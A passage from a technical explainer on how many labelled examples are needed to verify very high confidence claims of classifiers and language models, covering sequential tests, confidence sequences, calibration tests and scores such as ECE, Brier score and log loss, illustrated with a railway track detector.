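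Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found a more serious mistake in three recent papers that certify the safety of autonomous and neural-network-controlled systems. The papers used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one often enough. Their example has two test runs, each of which ends safely or unsafely. For one choice of settings, the method predicts "safe" unless both runs were unsafe. It then predicts "safe or unsafe", which can't be wrong. If the system is too dangerous, the guarantee holds only because the method gives this uninformative answer often enough, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often the system is unsafe. Coppola and Mazo recommend certifying safety with ordinary binomial intervals, such as Clopper and Pearson's.

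### After a failed test

The designs in the table assume that the team chooses k before it sees any results. A team running an error-free test may instead respond to the first error by extending the test to 4,744 outputs and accepting the detector if no second error turns up. Each test alone has a 5 percent chance of passing a detector at the limit, but the extension raises the overall chance to 7.6 percent. This is the 5 percent chance of passing the first test plus a 2.6 percent chance of making exactly one error in the first 2,995 outputs and none in the rest. If the team is willing to extend the test up to four times, the overall chance is nearly 12 percent.

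If the team could extend the test any number of times, it would eventually accept any model whose true error rate equals the maximum allowed. The observed error rate fluctuates around the true rate as labels accumulate, and at some point it will fall low enough to pass a bound that assumes the data are checked only once. Checking the bound after every batch of labels has the same effect. Stopping at the first error is harmless in a test that allows no errors, because the model has already failed.

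Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied what to do after a failure in the test of a reactor's protection system. The test had to show, with 99 percent confidence, that the probability of failure on demand was no more than 0.001, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. With one failure, 6,636 demands in total would support the same claim. But no regulator would license a system with a known fault, so the engineers would have to repair it. One proposal was to give the repaired system the original test again, as if it were new.

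Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the earlier failures. Even without any repairs, a system that kept retaking the same test would eventually pass. They therefore include the earlier results in a Bayesian calculation, which starts by assuming that all values of the failure probability are equally likely and updates that assumption with each result. After one failure, the system needs 6,635 demands in total to pass. After two it needs 8,402, and after nine, 18,778. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system has to complete 5,635 more without a failure, which is a longer test than the original. If the first failure comes on demand 4,602, just short of passing, the repaired system has to complete 2,033 more.

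Each of these totals is one demand lower than the classical figure, but the engineers can apply them one after another only under the Bayesian interpretation. If a classical tester did the same, the chance of passing a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would rise from 1 percent to about 2 percent by the second extension.

Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, because a bound on the failure probability doesn't give the probability that the system will get through its next demands. If the requirement is instead a 99 percent probability of no failure in the next 46 demands, the first test still takes 4,602 demands, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Each failure adds slightly more than another 4,602 demands, no matter how late it occurs.

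Both rules assume that a repair never makes the system worse. Littlewood and Wright admit that a repair can do so, and that they have no model for this. The assumption is even weaker for a neural network, because repairing one usually means retraining it, which may change its answer to any image.

### Deciding label by label

Instead of fixing n, a team can plan from the start to decide after every label. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that does this by comparing two specific error rates. Suppose the good rate is 0.0001 and the bad one, the claimed limit, is 0.001, and that the team accepts a 5 percent risk of deciding wrongly in either case. It keeps a running score, which is the logarithm of how much better the good rate explains the results than the bad one does:

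- A right output adds ln(0.9999/0.999), or 0.0009005.
- A wrong output adds ln(0.0001/0.001), or −2.3026.
- The team accepts the claim when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944, and rejects it at −2.944.

The team accepts the model after about 3,270 outputs without an error (2.944 / 0.0009005). Each error cancels the gain in score from about 2,560 correct outputs, so acceptance takes roughly 5,830 outputs with one error and 8,390 with two. A single error never leads to rejection, but two errors within the first 1,844 outputs do, and this alone eliminates 55 percent of models at the limit.

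A model with a true error rate of 0.0001 has a 72 percent chance of passing at 3,270 outputs, without an error. Such a model needs about 4,200 outputs on average and passes about 98 percent of the time. The fixed test with two allowed errors has a similar pass probability but always takes 6,296 outputs. A model with an error rate exactly at the limit passes 5.1 percent of the time rather than the intended 5, because the standard thresholds are approximations. Showing 99.99 percent, with a good model's error rate set at 0.00001, takes about 32,700 outputs if there are no errors and 25,600 more for each error.

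Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same two risks needs fewer examples on average at either of the two rates. The proof doesn't cover models with error rates in between, which can take longest. Sequential testing reduces the number of examples needed when the two rates are close, but the number can still be large. The University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* tabulates the averages for a 5 percent risk of failing a good model and a 10 percent risk of passing a bad one. With a good rate of 0.005 and a bad rate of 0.05, a good model takes 58 examples on average. Lowering the bad rate to 0.01, only twice the good one, raises that average to 1,289, and a model between the two rates takes up to about 1,863 on average.

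The examples must also be labelled in random order. In the reactor test that Littlewood and Wright describe, the engineers drew the demands at random but ran them in batches by type of accident. They could not stop at the first failure, because it might not have been the first in the order drawn. A team that labels its images journey by journey has the same problem, and should shuffle the images before labelling them.

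### The price of looking at any time

Wald's test ends in one of two decisions about one limit. A confidence sequence gives a team more freedom, for instance to check the upper bound every evening, publish it, and stop when the money runs out. It is a series of intervals, one after each label, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true error rate. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

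Much of the recent work, including *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), builds these sequences from an imaginary game. A player starts with one pound and bets that the model is better than its limit of 0.001. The player has some error rate q in mind. Each right output multiplies the money by (1 − q)/(1 − 0.001), and each wrong one by q/0.001. If the true error rate is exactly 0.001, the average multiplier is

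0.999 × (1 − q)/0.999 + 0.001 × q/0.001 = 1,

so the game is fair, and if the model is worse the player loses on average. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) derives its guarantee from a theorem known as Ville's inequality. In a game like this one, the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore look as often as it likes and accept the claim when the player has 20 pounds.

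Setting q to zero gives the error-free test, in which a player reaches 20 pounds after 2,995 right outputs but loses everything on a single error. With q at 0.0001, the player needs 3,327 right outputs, 11 percent more, but an error leaves a tenth of the money. To get a whole interval, the team plays a separate game against every possible error rate and keeps the rates against which the money has not yet reached 20 pounds. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) describes the reverse, in which a tester can reject a value as soon as it falls outside the confidence sequence.

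The player has to choose q without knowing how good the model is. To avoid guessing, the player can divide the first pound evenly among all values of q between zero and the limit, and the money will eventually reach 20 pounds for any model that is better than its limit. But this makes the test longer. With no errors, it takes about 4,510 outputs, 50 percent more than the fixed test. With one error it takes about 6,850 instead of 4,744, and with 17 errors about 31,700 instead of 25,500.

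A badly chosen confidence sequence requires far more labelled examples. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives formulas for two sequences that estimate how often an outcome occurs. The Hoeffding sequence does not account for how little the results vary, so even if no error ever occurs, it needs at least 1.8 million outputs before its 95 percent interval can fall below 0.001. The Bernstein sequence uses the observed variation and could reach that point with about 7,400 outputs at best.

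Most of these methods also assume an unlimited supply of labels. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) points out that a hard cap on the number of labels calls for different bets. Suppose a team can get at most 4,744 labels for a detector with a true error rate of 0.0001. If the team bets with q at 0.0001, the detector can't pass after an error before the 3,327th output, because recovering would take almost 5,900 labels in total. It therefore passes 72 percent of the time. If the team instead commits in advance to testing only once, after all 4,744 labels are in, and allows one error, the detector passes 92 percent of the time.

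## How are outputs with different confidences tested together?

A detector may report 99.93 percent confidence for one image and 99.998 percent for the next. The tests described so far ignore this difference because they put every output above a boundary into one group and compare the group's errors with a single limit. A team can instead use every reported value by comparing the number of errors it finds with the number expected if those values are correct.

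An output with reported confidence c has an implied chance of error of 1 − c. Over n outputs, the expected number of errors is the sum

E = (1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + ... + (1 − cₙ).

Suppose a detector gives 10,000 "track clear" reports at 99.93 percent confidence and another 10,000 at 99.998 percent. If it is calibrated, we expect 7 errors in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so it should make about 7.2 errors in all 20,000. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) sets up the test in this general form. It treats each output as a separate draw with its own probability of being right, and tests the hypothesis that the reported probabilities are the true ones.

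The number of errors then follows the Poisson-binomial distribution, which is the binomial distribution with a different probability for each draw. A program can compute it by adding the outputs one at a time. It starts with a probability of 1 for no errors, and each new output changes the probabilities by the rule

P_new(k errors) = c × P_old(k errors) + (1 − c) × P_old(k − 1 errors).

*Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Data* (2013) warned that few statistical packages offered the distribution and that computing it could be slow and numerically unstable. These problems are no longer much of an obstacle when errors are rare. The rule only adds positive numbers, which helps keep the calculation stable, and the program can stop at a few hundred errors, so an ordinary laptop can process 100,000 outputs in seconds.

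At high confidence the team doesn't need that, because the Poisson formula with λ = E is close enough. Barbour and Hall proved in 1984 that its probabilities are off by at most the largest implied chance of error in the set. If every output reports at least 99.9 percent confidence, they are off by at most 0.001. With 7.2 errors expected, a calibrated detector makes 12 or more errors about 6.3 percent of the time and 13 or more about 3.3 percent of the time, so a team testing at the 5 percent level would reject the reported values at 13 or more errors.

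The Poisson approximation is inaccurate when the outcomes are not rare. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a language model estimated its probability of solving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. The probabilities add up to 53.67, but the model solved only 9. The Poisson-binomial probability of 9 or fewer successes is 1.1 × 10^-24, while the Poisson formula gives about 6 × 10^-14. The forecasts were far too confident by either figure, but the Poisson figure is too large by a factor of more than ten billion.

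The normal curve is a poor approximation when few errors are expected. If a team expects one error, five or more occur 0.37 percent of the time, but a normal curve with the same mean and spread gives a chance of 0.003 percent. Using it would make the evidence against the detector look about a hundred times stronger than it is.

An error total can be consistent with the reported values without supporting them. Suppose the team expects 7.2 errors and finds 7. The 95 percent upper bound is then 13.1, so the detector could still be wrong 1.8 times as often as it reports. To support the claim that the true total is no higher than the reported one, the team can use the thresholds from the fixed tests with allowed errors, replacing n times the limit with E. With 7.2 expected errors, the test allows at most two.

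Outputs at exactly 100 percent need separate treatment, because they add nothing to E and a single error among them refutes the claim. They are common, partly because 32-bit arithmetic rounds the softmax score to 1 once the gap between two raw values reaches about 17. Language models that state their confidence in words or digits also favour round figures. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that on one test 91 percent of the figures from ordinary chat models and 61 percent of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5 percent. A model that uses only such multiples states nothing between 95 and 100 percent, so it never makes a 99.9 percent claim that can be tested.

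### A good total can hide a bad top group

Suppose a team labels 100,000 outputs at 99.9 percent and 10,000 at 99.99 percent.

| Reported confidence | Outputs | Expected errors | Observed errors | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 51 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 in 9 million |
| Together | 110,000 | 101 | 110 | 20 percent |

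The total looks ordinary because a count with an expected value of 101 varies by about 10 from one sample to the next, and the top group has only 9 more errors than expected. A test at the 5 percent level would not reject the total until it reached 119. If the lower group performed exactly as reported, the top group could make 18 errors instead of 1 and still pass. Yet in this example both groups are wrong once in 1,000, so the top group's higher confidence is unjustified, and a train that relies on it faces ten times the stated risk.

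Pooling hides even more when one part of the output is underconfident, because the underconfidence offsets overconfidence elsewhere. In a test by Michael and colleagues, a model guesses the age at which a person will die from their sex and current age, then gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability. The models gave an average of 34 percent on the 1-year questions, when the true figure was 10 percent, and 81 percent on the 20-year questions, when it was 92 percent. OpenAI's o3 was almost perfectly calibrated on average, giving 54.1 percent when the true figure was 54.2 percent, but its overconfidence still rose by about 2 points for every 10 points of added difficulty.

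Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues object that the choice of boundaries between confidence groups is fairly arbitrary and lets an analyst fudge the result, on purpose or not. They propose sorting the outputs by confidence and plotting the running total of the differences between outcome and reported probability. A calibrated model gives a roughly flat line, and a slope in any part of the line shows miscalibration at those confidences.

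The graph needs no groups, but a single summary number taken from it can miss the failure in the table. That number is the graph's range divided by the standard deviation of the total across all outputs, which is about 10 errors here. It averages 1.6 for a calibrated model, and the top group's 9 extra errors move the line by only 0.9 standard deviations. A team that cares about 99.99 percent has to examine that part of the graph separately, using its own standard deviation, and this requires a boundary. The team should set the boundary before anyone labels the outputs. Otherwise it can place the boundary just above the most confident error and get an error-free group from any detector.

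### Few labels, many images

In the example above, the team paid for 110,000 labels but could not have supported a claim of 99.99 percent. Only 10,000 of the labelled outputs were in the top group, and even with no errors, that many support a claim of only about 99.97 percent. Moving 20,000 labels from the lower group to the top one would have been enough, provided that the detector was accurate enough and the team had the extra top-group images to label.

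Collecting enough images can be harder than labelling them. If a confidence group makes up a share f of all images, a test with n labels needs about n/f images, though only those in the group need labels. A 99.99 percent claim requires 29,956 error-free outputs, so a group with a share of 10 percent needs about 300,000 images, and one with a share of 1 percent needs about 3 million. The number that fall in the group varies a little by chance, but collecting 1 percent more images than n/f gives about a 96 percent chance of having enough.

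If one image in 1,000 shows fog and leads to a "track clear" report at 99.99 percent or above, the team has to collect about 30 million images to get the 29,956 it needs to test a separate claim for fog. If it keeps only one image per minute to avoid near-copies, one train would have to run nonstop for 57 years, or 100 trains for almost seven months. Seeking out fog would be faster, but the team would then have to show that the fog it found is like the fog on the line.

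Narrower confidence groups have the same problem. Splitting the top group at 99.999 percent creates a new group that needs about 300,000 labels of its own, even if the test finds no errors, and that group may contain only a fraction of the outputs.

### Several groups at once

If a team tests 20 calibrated groups, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64 percent. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Lee and colleagues describe it for models that can report only a limited set of confidence values. They apply an exact binomial test to each value and reject calibration if any p-value falls below the stricter threshold.

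In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), six language models answered 41 questions about a set of financial documents, three times each, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for every answer. When Anthropic's Fable 5 received only the relevant documents, its stated confidences implied about 10.1 wrong answers out of 123. It gave 13, which a calibrated model would match or exceed about one time in five. But of the 20 answers it gave with a confidence from 80 to 89, 7 were wrong, against an expected 2.8. A calibrated model would get at least 7 wrong 1.4 percent of the time. Because there are four confidence bands, the corrected significance threshold is 1.25 percent, which this result just misses. The three answers to each question are also not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the 1.4 percent suggests.

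When the tests are meant to support a safety claim, whether they need a correction depends on how the railway uses the results. If the train may run only when every group passes, the team can test each group at the full 5 percent. A group that exceeds its limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, and the detector can't be accepted unless that group passes.

Requiring every group to pass its own test can make the overall chance of passing low. If ten groups each have an error rate one-tenth of their limit, each has a 74 percent chance of passing a test that allows no errors, but the chance that all ten pass is only 5 percent. Allowing up to three errors per group raises the chance that all ten pass to about 92 percent. For a limit of 0.0001, that takes about 77,500 labels per group, or 775,000 altogether.

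If the railway instead lets the train rely on the detector in whichever conditions pass, each pass is a separate claim, and ten bad groups would produce at least one false pass 40 percent of the time. The correction lowers δ from 0.05 to 0.005 for each of the ten groups, which raises the size of an error-free test from 29,956 outputs per group to 52,981. This 77 percent increase is modest for ten claims. The team can avoid it by fixing the order of the tests in advance, for instance daylight, then rain, then fog, and stopping at the first failure. Every test can then use δ = 0.05, because the team can make a second false claim only after making a first.

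Medical statisticians often combine the results from all groups into one figure. *Risk models for breast cancer and their validation* (2019) describes sorting women into ten groups by predicted risk, comparing observed with expected cancers in each, and summing the differences into a chi-squared statistic. According to the paper, spreading the test over many groups limits its power to detect bad calibration. The statistic is also unreliable when errors are rare. If a group has 0.1 expected errors and one occurs, it contributes (1 − 0.1)²/0.1 = 8.1. The usual 5 percent threshold for a single group is 3.84, so one error is enough to fail the test, and a calibrated detector would fail it 9.5 percent of the time.

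The paper's alternative is Poisson regression, which fits a line relating the logarithm of the observed rate to the logarithm of the predicted rate. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0 means that the predictions carry no information. The detector with 100 errors at 99.9 percent and 10 at 99.99 percent has a slope of exactly 0, with a standard error of 0.14, so the regression detects the failure that the total hid. But the regression needs errors to fit a line to, and a team with a good detector may have hardly any.

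### When the rate has to equal the stated value

The same result can support the claim that a detector is wrong at most as often as its reported confidence implies, yet count against the claim that the two rates are equal. If a team expects three errors and finds none, it has just enough evidence for the first claim. But a calibrated detector would make no errors only 5 percent of the time, so the result also suggests that the detector is underconfident.

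To measure how close the rate is to its stated value, the team needs errors to count. The standard error of an observed error rate is about √(p/n), and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Setting this equal to a fraction r of p and solving for n gives

n ≈ 3.84 / (p × r²).

| Precision | Expected errors | Outputs at p = 0.001 | Outputs at p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
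| plus or minus a half | 15.4 | 15,400 | 154,000 |
| plus or minus a quarter | 61.5 | 61,500 | 615,000 |
| plus or minus a tenth | 384 | 384,000 | 3.84 million |

Even the roughest precision in the table takes five times as many labels as the error-free test. The formula also understates the uncertainty at that precision, because it treats the distribution of the error count as symmetrical. If the team finds 15 errors in 154,000 outputs, the exact interval runs from 0.000055 to 0.000161, so the upper end is 61 percent above the stated value rather than the 50 percent the formula gives.

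These numbers describe the width of the interval, and a test of equality needs more outputs. With 154,000 outputs, the interval would fit between 0.5 and 1.5 times the stated error rate only by luck. For a calibrated detector to have a 90 percent chance of showing that its error rate lies in this range, the team needs roughly 450,000 outputs. If another program will multiply the detector's probabilities by those of a radar, the team should first ask whether that program needs 99.99 percent confidence rather than 99.9.

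### What an assumed order can add

Banks have long had to estimate default probabilities for their best-rated borrowers, who may go years without a default. An estimate of zero would let a bank hold too little capital. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005), two researchers at Germany's central bank, propose a way to get more out of such data. They assume only that the ratings put borrowers in the right order, so that grade A defaults no more often than B, and B no more often than C.

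Grade A's default probability is then highest when all three grades have the same default probability. In that case, the bank can treat all the borrowers as a single sample to bound the probability for A. For B, it can use the borrowers in B and C. Their example has 800 borrowers and no defaults in a year.

| Grade | Borrowers | 95 percent upper bound, grade alone | With the assumed order |
|---|---|---|---|
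| A | 100 | 2.95 percent | 0.37 percent |
| B | 400 | 0.75 percent | 0.43 percent |
| C | 300 | 0.99 percent | 0.99 percent |

Grade A gains most, and C gains nothing because there is no worse grade to pool it with. Defaults in worse grades also raise the bounds for better ones. With two defaults in B and one in C, the bound for A rises to 0.97 percent, although no borrower in A has defaulted. This is more than twice the default rate of the whole portfolio, and Pluto and Tasche offer a way to scale the figures down for banks that find them too cautious. That scaling is unsuitable for a safety argument because it would give up the guarantee.

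*Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) describes the method as widely used and spells out its assumptions about independence. These assumptions matter because a recession hits many borrowers at once. When Pluto and Tasche allowed for the lowest correlation that the international capital rules use for corporate loans, the bound for C rose from 0.99 to 2.78 percent.

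For the train detector, confidence can take the place of the rating. Suppose the team has 10,000 outputs at 99.99 percent or above and 30,000 between 99.9 and 99.99 percent, all without an error. The top group alone has an upper bound of 0.0003 on its error rate. If the team may assume that the top group is at least as reliable as the group below, the bound falls to 0.000075, which is under the 0.0001 that the 99.99 percent claim allows.

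But this gain depends on the lower group being much more accurate than its reported confidence implies. If that group is wrong 1 time in 2,000, it makes 15 errors, and the combined bound is 0.00058, worse than the 0.0003 from the top group alone. So for a detector calibrated in both groups, the assumed order adds almost nothing.

The order can also be wrong. Pluto and Tasche assume it is correct, but show that if B has two defaults and C has none, the bound for C comes out below the bound for B, which contradicts the order. They suggest raising the default count in C until the order is restored, but add that the bank would then have to make sure its ratings rank borrowers correctly. A detector could get the order wrong if, for example, fog left an image so featureless that the network reported 99.999 percent confidence for it, but 99.9 percent for an ordinary track in sunshine.

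A model that ranks outputs fairly well on average can still fail on those it is most confident about. The language model that scored the 87 open problems gave a solved problem a higher score than an unsolved one about 71 percent of the time, but the only problem it gave a probability of at least 90 percent remained unsolved.

*CropCop* (2026) describes a compact plant-disease classifier that sorts photographs into 120 classes of crop and condition, and reports the classifier's accuracy when it answers only above certain confidence thresholds. We can use these figures to work out how many of the 16,363 test images it got wrong in each confidence range, starting with the highest.

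| Images, most confident first | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 13,045 | 42 | 0.32 percent |
| Next 1,670 or so | 5 | 0.3 percent |
| Next 800 or so | 4 | 0.5 percent |
| Next 500 or so | 44 | 9 percent |
| Last 340 or so | 157 | 46 percent |

Confidence separates the bad images from the rest very well, but among the top 95 percent of images, the error rate hardly changes from one slice to the next. It is therefore unclear whether the assumed order holds in this range. Equal error rates are the cautious case on which Pluto and Tasche base their bound. Checking the order within the top group would require enough errors there to compare, and finding them would take the same amount of labelling that the assumption was meant to avoid.

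### Error counts from recent models

It can take very few labels to refute a high confidence. In Sánchez's study, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the relevant documents, its confidence was at least 90 percent on all 123 answers and averaged 98.5 percent. The Poisson formula requires only that average, which gives 123 × 0.015, or about 1.8, expected errors. The model made 21, and the chance of that many would be about 1 in 10^15 if its confidences were deserved.

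That figure assumes the 123 answers are independent, which they are not. A harsh correction is to count the three answers to each question as one, which leaves about 7 wrong out of 41 when 0.6 were expected. The chance of at least that many errors is still only about 4 in a million. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because they used a different date format or abbreviation. A more lenient version changed 46 verdicts across all six models and both test conditions, or about four per set of 123 answers, so strict grading probably explains only a small part of the gap.

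Twenty answers can be enough to show that a model is overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on questions from a prediction market. The best-calibrated of them, a version of Claude, made 20 predictions at 90 percent confidence or more and got 6 wrong, while its stated confidences implied about 1.1 errors. A calibrated model would get that many wrong less than once in 1,000 tries. Another model made 104 such predictions and got 69 wrong, when its stated confidences implied at most about 10 errors.

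None of these groups lies wholly above 99 percent, but *CropCop* reports counts in that range. Of its 252 errors, 82 had a confidence above 0.95, 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999. About 2,670 images must have scored above 0.99 for the 18 errors to support the claim that such answers are right at least 99 percent of the time. The 18 errors can also be tested against the exact scores, because each image adds one minus its confidence to the expected number of errors. All 18 lie between 0.99 and 0.999, where each image adds between 0.001 and 0.01. If the total for that range is below 11.6, 18 errors are too many at the 5 percent level.

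The group scoring above 0.999 had no errors, which would support 99.9 percent if it contains at least 2,995 images. It can't support 99.99 percent, because only 16,111 of the test images were classified correctly. Even if all of them had scored above 0.999, they would support at most 99.981 percent at 95 percent statistical confidence.

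## Why do the usual calibration scores not settle the question?

Papers on calibration usually sum up a model in a single score, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort all the labelled outputs into groups by reported confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its outputs that are right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. If group b contains n_b of the n outputs, then

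ECE = sum over all groups of (n_b / n) × |share right in b − average reported confidence in b|.

Suppose a detector gives 99.99 percent confidence to half of its outputs, but only 99.9 percent of those are right. The detector makes ten times as many errors in this group as that confidence implies. But the gap between confidence and accuracy is only 0.0009, and because the group is half of the outputs, it adds 0.00045 to the ECE. For comparison, Guo and colleagues' often-cited ECE for a network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, is 0.012 after temperature scaling.

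Even this small contribution can disappear. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width, so the top one runs from 93.3 to 100 percent. Suppose it also contains a tenth as many outputs at 95 percent confidence as at 99.99 percent, and these are right 95.9 percent of the time. Their underconfidence exactly cancels the overconfidence at 99.99 percent, so the group's gap is zero.

### A calibrated detector does not score zero

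In a finite sample, chance pushes the share of right outputs above or below its true value, and the ECE counts a deviation in either direction as a gap. A detector that is perfectly calibrated at 99.99 percent makes no errors in 1,000 outputs about nine times out of ten, and the measured gap is then 0.0001. With one error, the gap is 0.0009. The average gap over all possible results is about 0.00018, which is larger than the detector's true error rate of 0.0001. The average gap falls to 0.00007 with 10,000 outputs and to 0.000025 with 100,000.

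A detector that is wrong ten times as often still has a good chance of making no errors on a sample of this size, and its measured gap would then also be 0.0001.

The rest of the test set adds more noise. Suppose a team labels 10,000 outputs, half with 99.99 percent confidence and half with 80 percent, and the detector is perfectly calibrated at 80 percent. Chance variation in the 80 percent half alone adds 0.0023 to the ECE on average. If the detector made ten times as many errors as it should at 99.99 percent, that would add only 0.00045, a fifth as much.

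Smaller groups make the noise worse. If every output had its own group, a calibrated detector that always reports 80 percent confidence would have a gap of 0.2 for each right output and 0.8 for each wrong one, so its ECE would be about 0.32. Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, call an ECE computed this way "typically meaningless".

Larger groups hide real miscalibration. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that averaging a model's scores within groups can only lower its calibration error or leave it unchanged. They tried this on ImageNet with a network whose scores they had adjusted by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. On 25,000 other images, 15 groups gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer groups showed that the true figure was at least twice as high. (They used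 the root of the mean squared gap, and found the same pattern with the ECE.)

The number of labels needed also depends on the number of groups. Kumar and colleagues compare two ways to estimate the mean squared gap for a model that can report only B different confidences. The obvious one puts the observed shares straight into the formula, and the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to B. The other, which comes from meteorology, subtracts the average amount that chance adds to each squared gap. The remaining errors are positive in some groups and negative in others, so they partly cancel, and the number of labels needed grows only in proportion to √B. With this method, going from 100 possible confidences to 10,000 takes ten times as many labels instead of a hundred times.

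However, the correction can't compensate for a sample that contains no errors. If 1,000 outputs given 99.99 percent confidence are all correct, the corrected estimate is the same whether the true error rate is 0.0001 or 0.001.

### Brier score and log loss

Some scores avoid groups by giving each output its own penalty. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. At 99.99 percent confidence, a right output has a log loss of 0.0001 and a wrong one 9.21. Both are *proper* scores, meaning a model gets the best result on average by reporting the true probability.

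| Reported confidence | True share right | Average Brier score | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99 percent | 99.99 percent | 0.0001000 | 0.00102 |
| 99.9 percent | 99.9 percent | 0.0009990 | 0.00791 |
| 99.99 percent | 99.9 percent | 0.0009998 | 0.00931 |

The detectors in the last two rows are wrong equally often, but only the last one overstates its confidence. The overstatement raises its Brier score by less than a tenth of a percent. As Kumar and colleagues note, the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a term for how well the model separates easy cases from hard ones. Here the squared calibration error is 0.0009², or 0.00000081, and the other term makes up almost all of the score.

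Log loss is much more sensitive. Reporting 99.99 percent confidence when only 99.9 percent is deserved raises it by 18 percent on average, but a team can see this only if its sample contains errors. At 99.99 percent confidence, a single wrong output adds as much to the total loss as 92,000 right ones. If the sample contains only right outputs, every detector that reports 99.99 percent has a log loss of 0.0001, however often it is wrong in the long run.

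One error at exactly 100 percent confidence makes the log loss infinite. Software often avoids this by capping confidence just below 1, but then the choice of cap sets the penalty. The penalty for such an error is 16 with a cap at 1 − 10^-7 and 35 with a cap at 1 − 10^-15.

### Testing a whole model

More labels don't always solve the problem. The scores between 99.8 and 100 percent could be divided into extremely thin stripes, with the detector always right in every other stripe and wrong twice as often as it reports in the rest. Its error rate would look correct in any wider group. A finite sample would put at most one output in nearly every stripe, so the labels would look just like those from a calibrated detector. This is why a smoothness condition is needed, as Lee and colleagues proved.

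When the true frequency changes smoothly with the score, their test compares the corrected squared gap at several group widths with what a calibrated model would produce. They add that passing the test does not prove a model is calibrated.

Hu and colleagues avoid the smoothness condition by measuring *distance to calibration*, which is roughly the average change in reported confidence that would make the model calibrated. Thin stripes hardly affect this distance, because a tiny change in the scores merges neighbouring stripes. Their test needs about 1/g² labels to tell a perfectly calibrated model from one at a distance of g or more. It is right with a probability of at least two-thirds, and repeating it on new data and taking the majority result raises that probability. They prove that the same task takes at least about 1/g^2.5 labels with several common variants of the ECE.

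In the example where half the outputs report 99.99 percent confidence but are wrong ten times as often as that implies, the distance to calibration is 0.00045 if the other half is calibrated. With that distance as g, the formula 1/g² gives nearly 5 million labels, before any constant factor.

A score that a team can measure may still be a poor guide to decisions. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) report in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that the ECE gives useful guarantees for decisions but often can't be estimated from data in practice. Distance to calibration can be estimated, but it lacks those guarantees. They propose a score that can be estimated and show that it is also useful for decisions. To compute it, a team multiplies the gap between confidence and accuracy in every possible confidence range by that range's share of all outputs, then takes the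 largest result. Testing one confidence group is similar, except that the team chooses the range beforehand.

In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) ask how much users could improve their decisions by reinterpreting the scores, for instance by treating every 99.99 percent as 99.9 percent. If users may choose any reinterpretation, no finite sample is enough to estimate the improvement. If they must keep the scores in the same order, about 1/g² labels are enough to estimate it to within g, ignoring logarithmic factors. For other families of reinterpretations, the number is at most about d/g², where d measures how flexible the family is.

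*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) points out that the smooth calibration error, a close relative of distance to calibration, only gives a bound on losses from bad decisions that is proportional to its square root. To keep the loss below 0.0001, a team would need a score of about 10^-8, and measuring that takes on the order of 10^16 labels. The paper proposes a different score that avoids the square root, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) claims that its rank-based score is both measurable and useful.

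Even a score designed for decisions can make a serious danger look small. Running a train whenever the detector reports at least 99.99 percent confidence implies that a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Gopalan and colleagues limit the stakes of any decision to 1, so if a collision has a loss of 1, a needless stop has a loss of 0.0001. When the true error rate is 0.001, running has an average loss of 0.001, and stopping instead would save 0.0009. If this happens on half of all outputs, the avoidable loss averages 0.00045 per image, which is equivalent to four and a half needless stops for every image.

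Building a calibrated model is a different task from checking an existing one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) puts the number of examples needed to learn a model with an ECE of at most g at about 1/g², ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner can choose which confidences its model reports, and may use only a few, but a team checking a finished detector has to take its scores as they are.

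### A claimed law for rare errors

None of these formulas depends on how often the model is wrong. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tries to account for the error rate and concludes that better models are harder to audit. In the paper, m is the number of labels, ε is the model's overall error rate, and L limits how fast the gap between accuracy and confidence can change. With L = 1, the gap can change by at most 0.01 between two confidence scores that are 0.01 apart.

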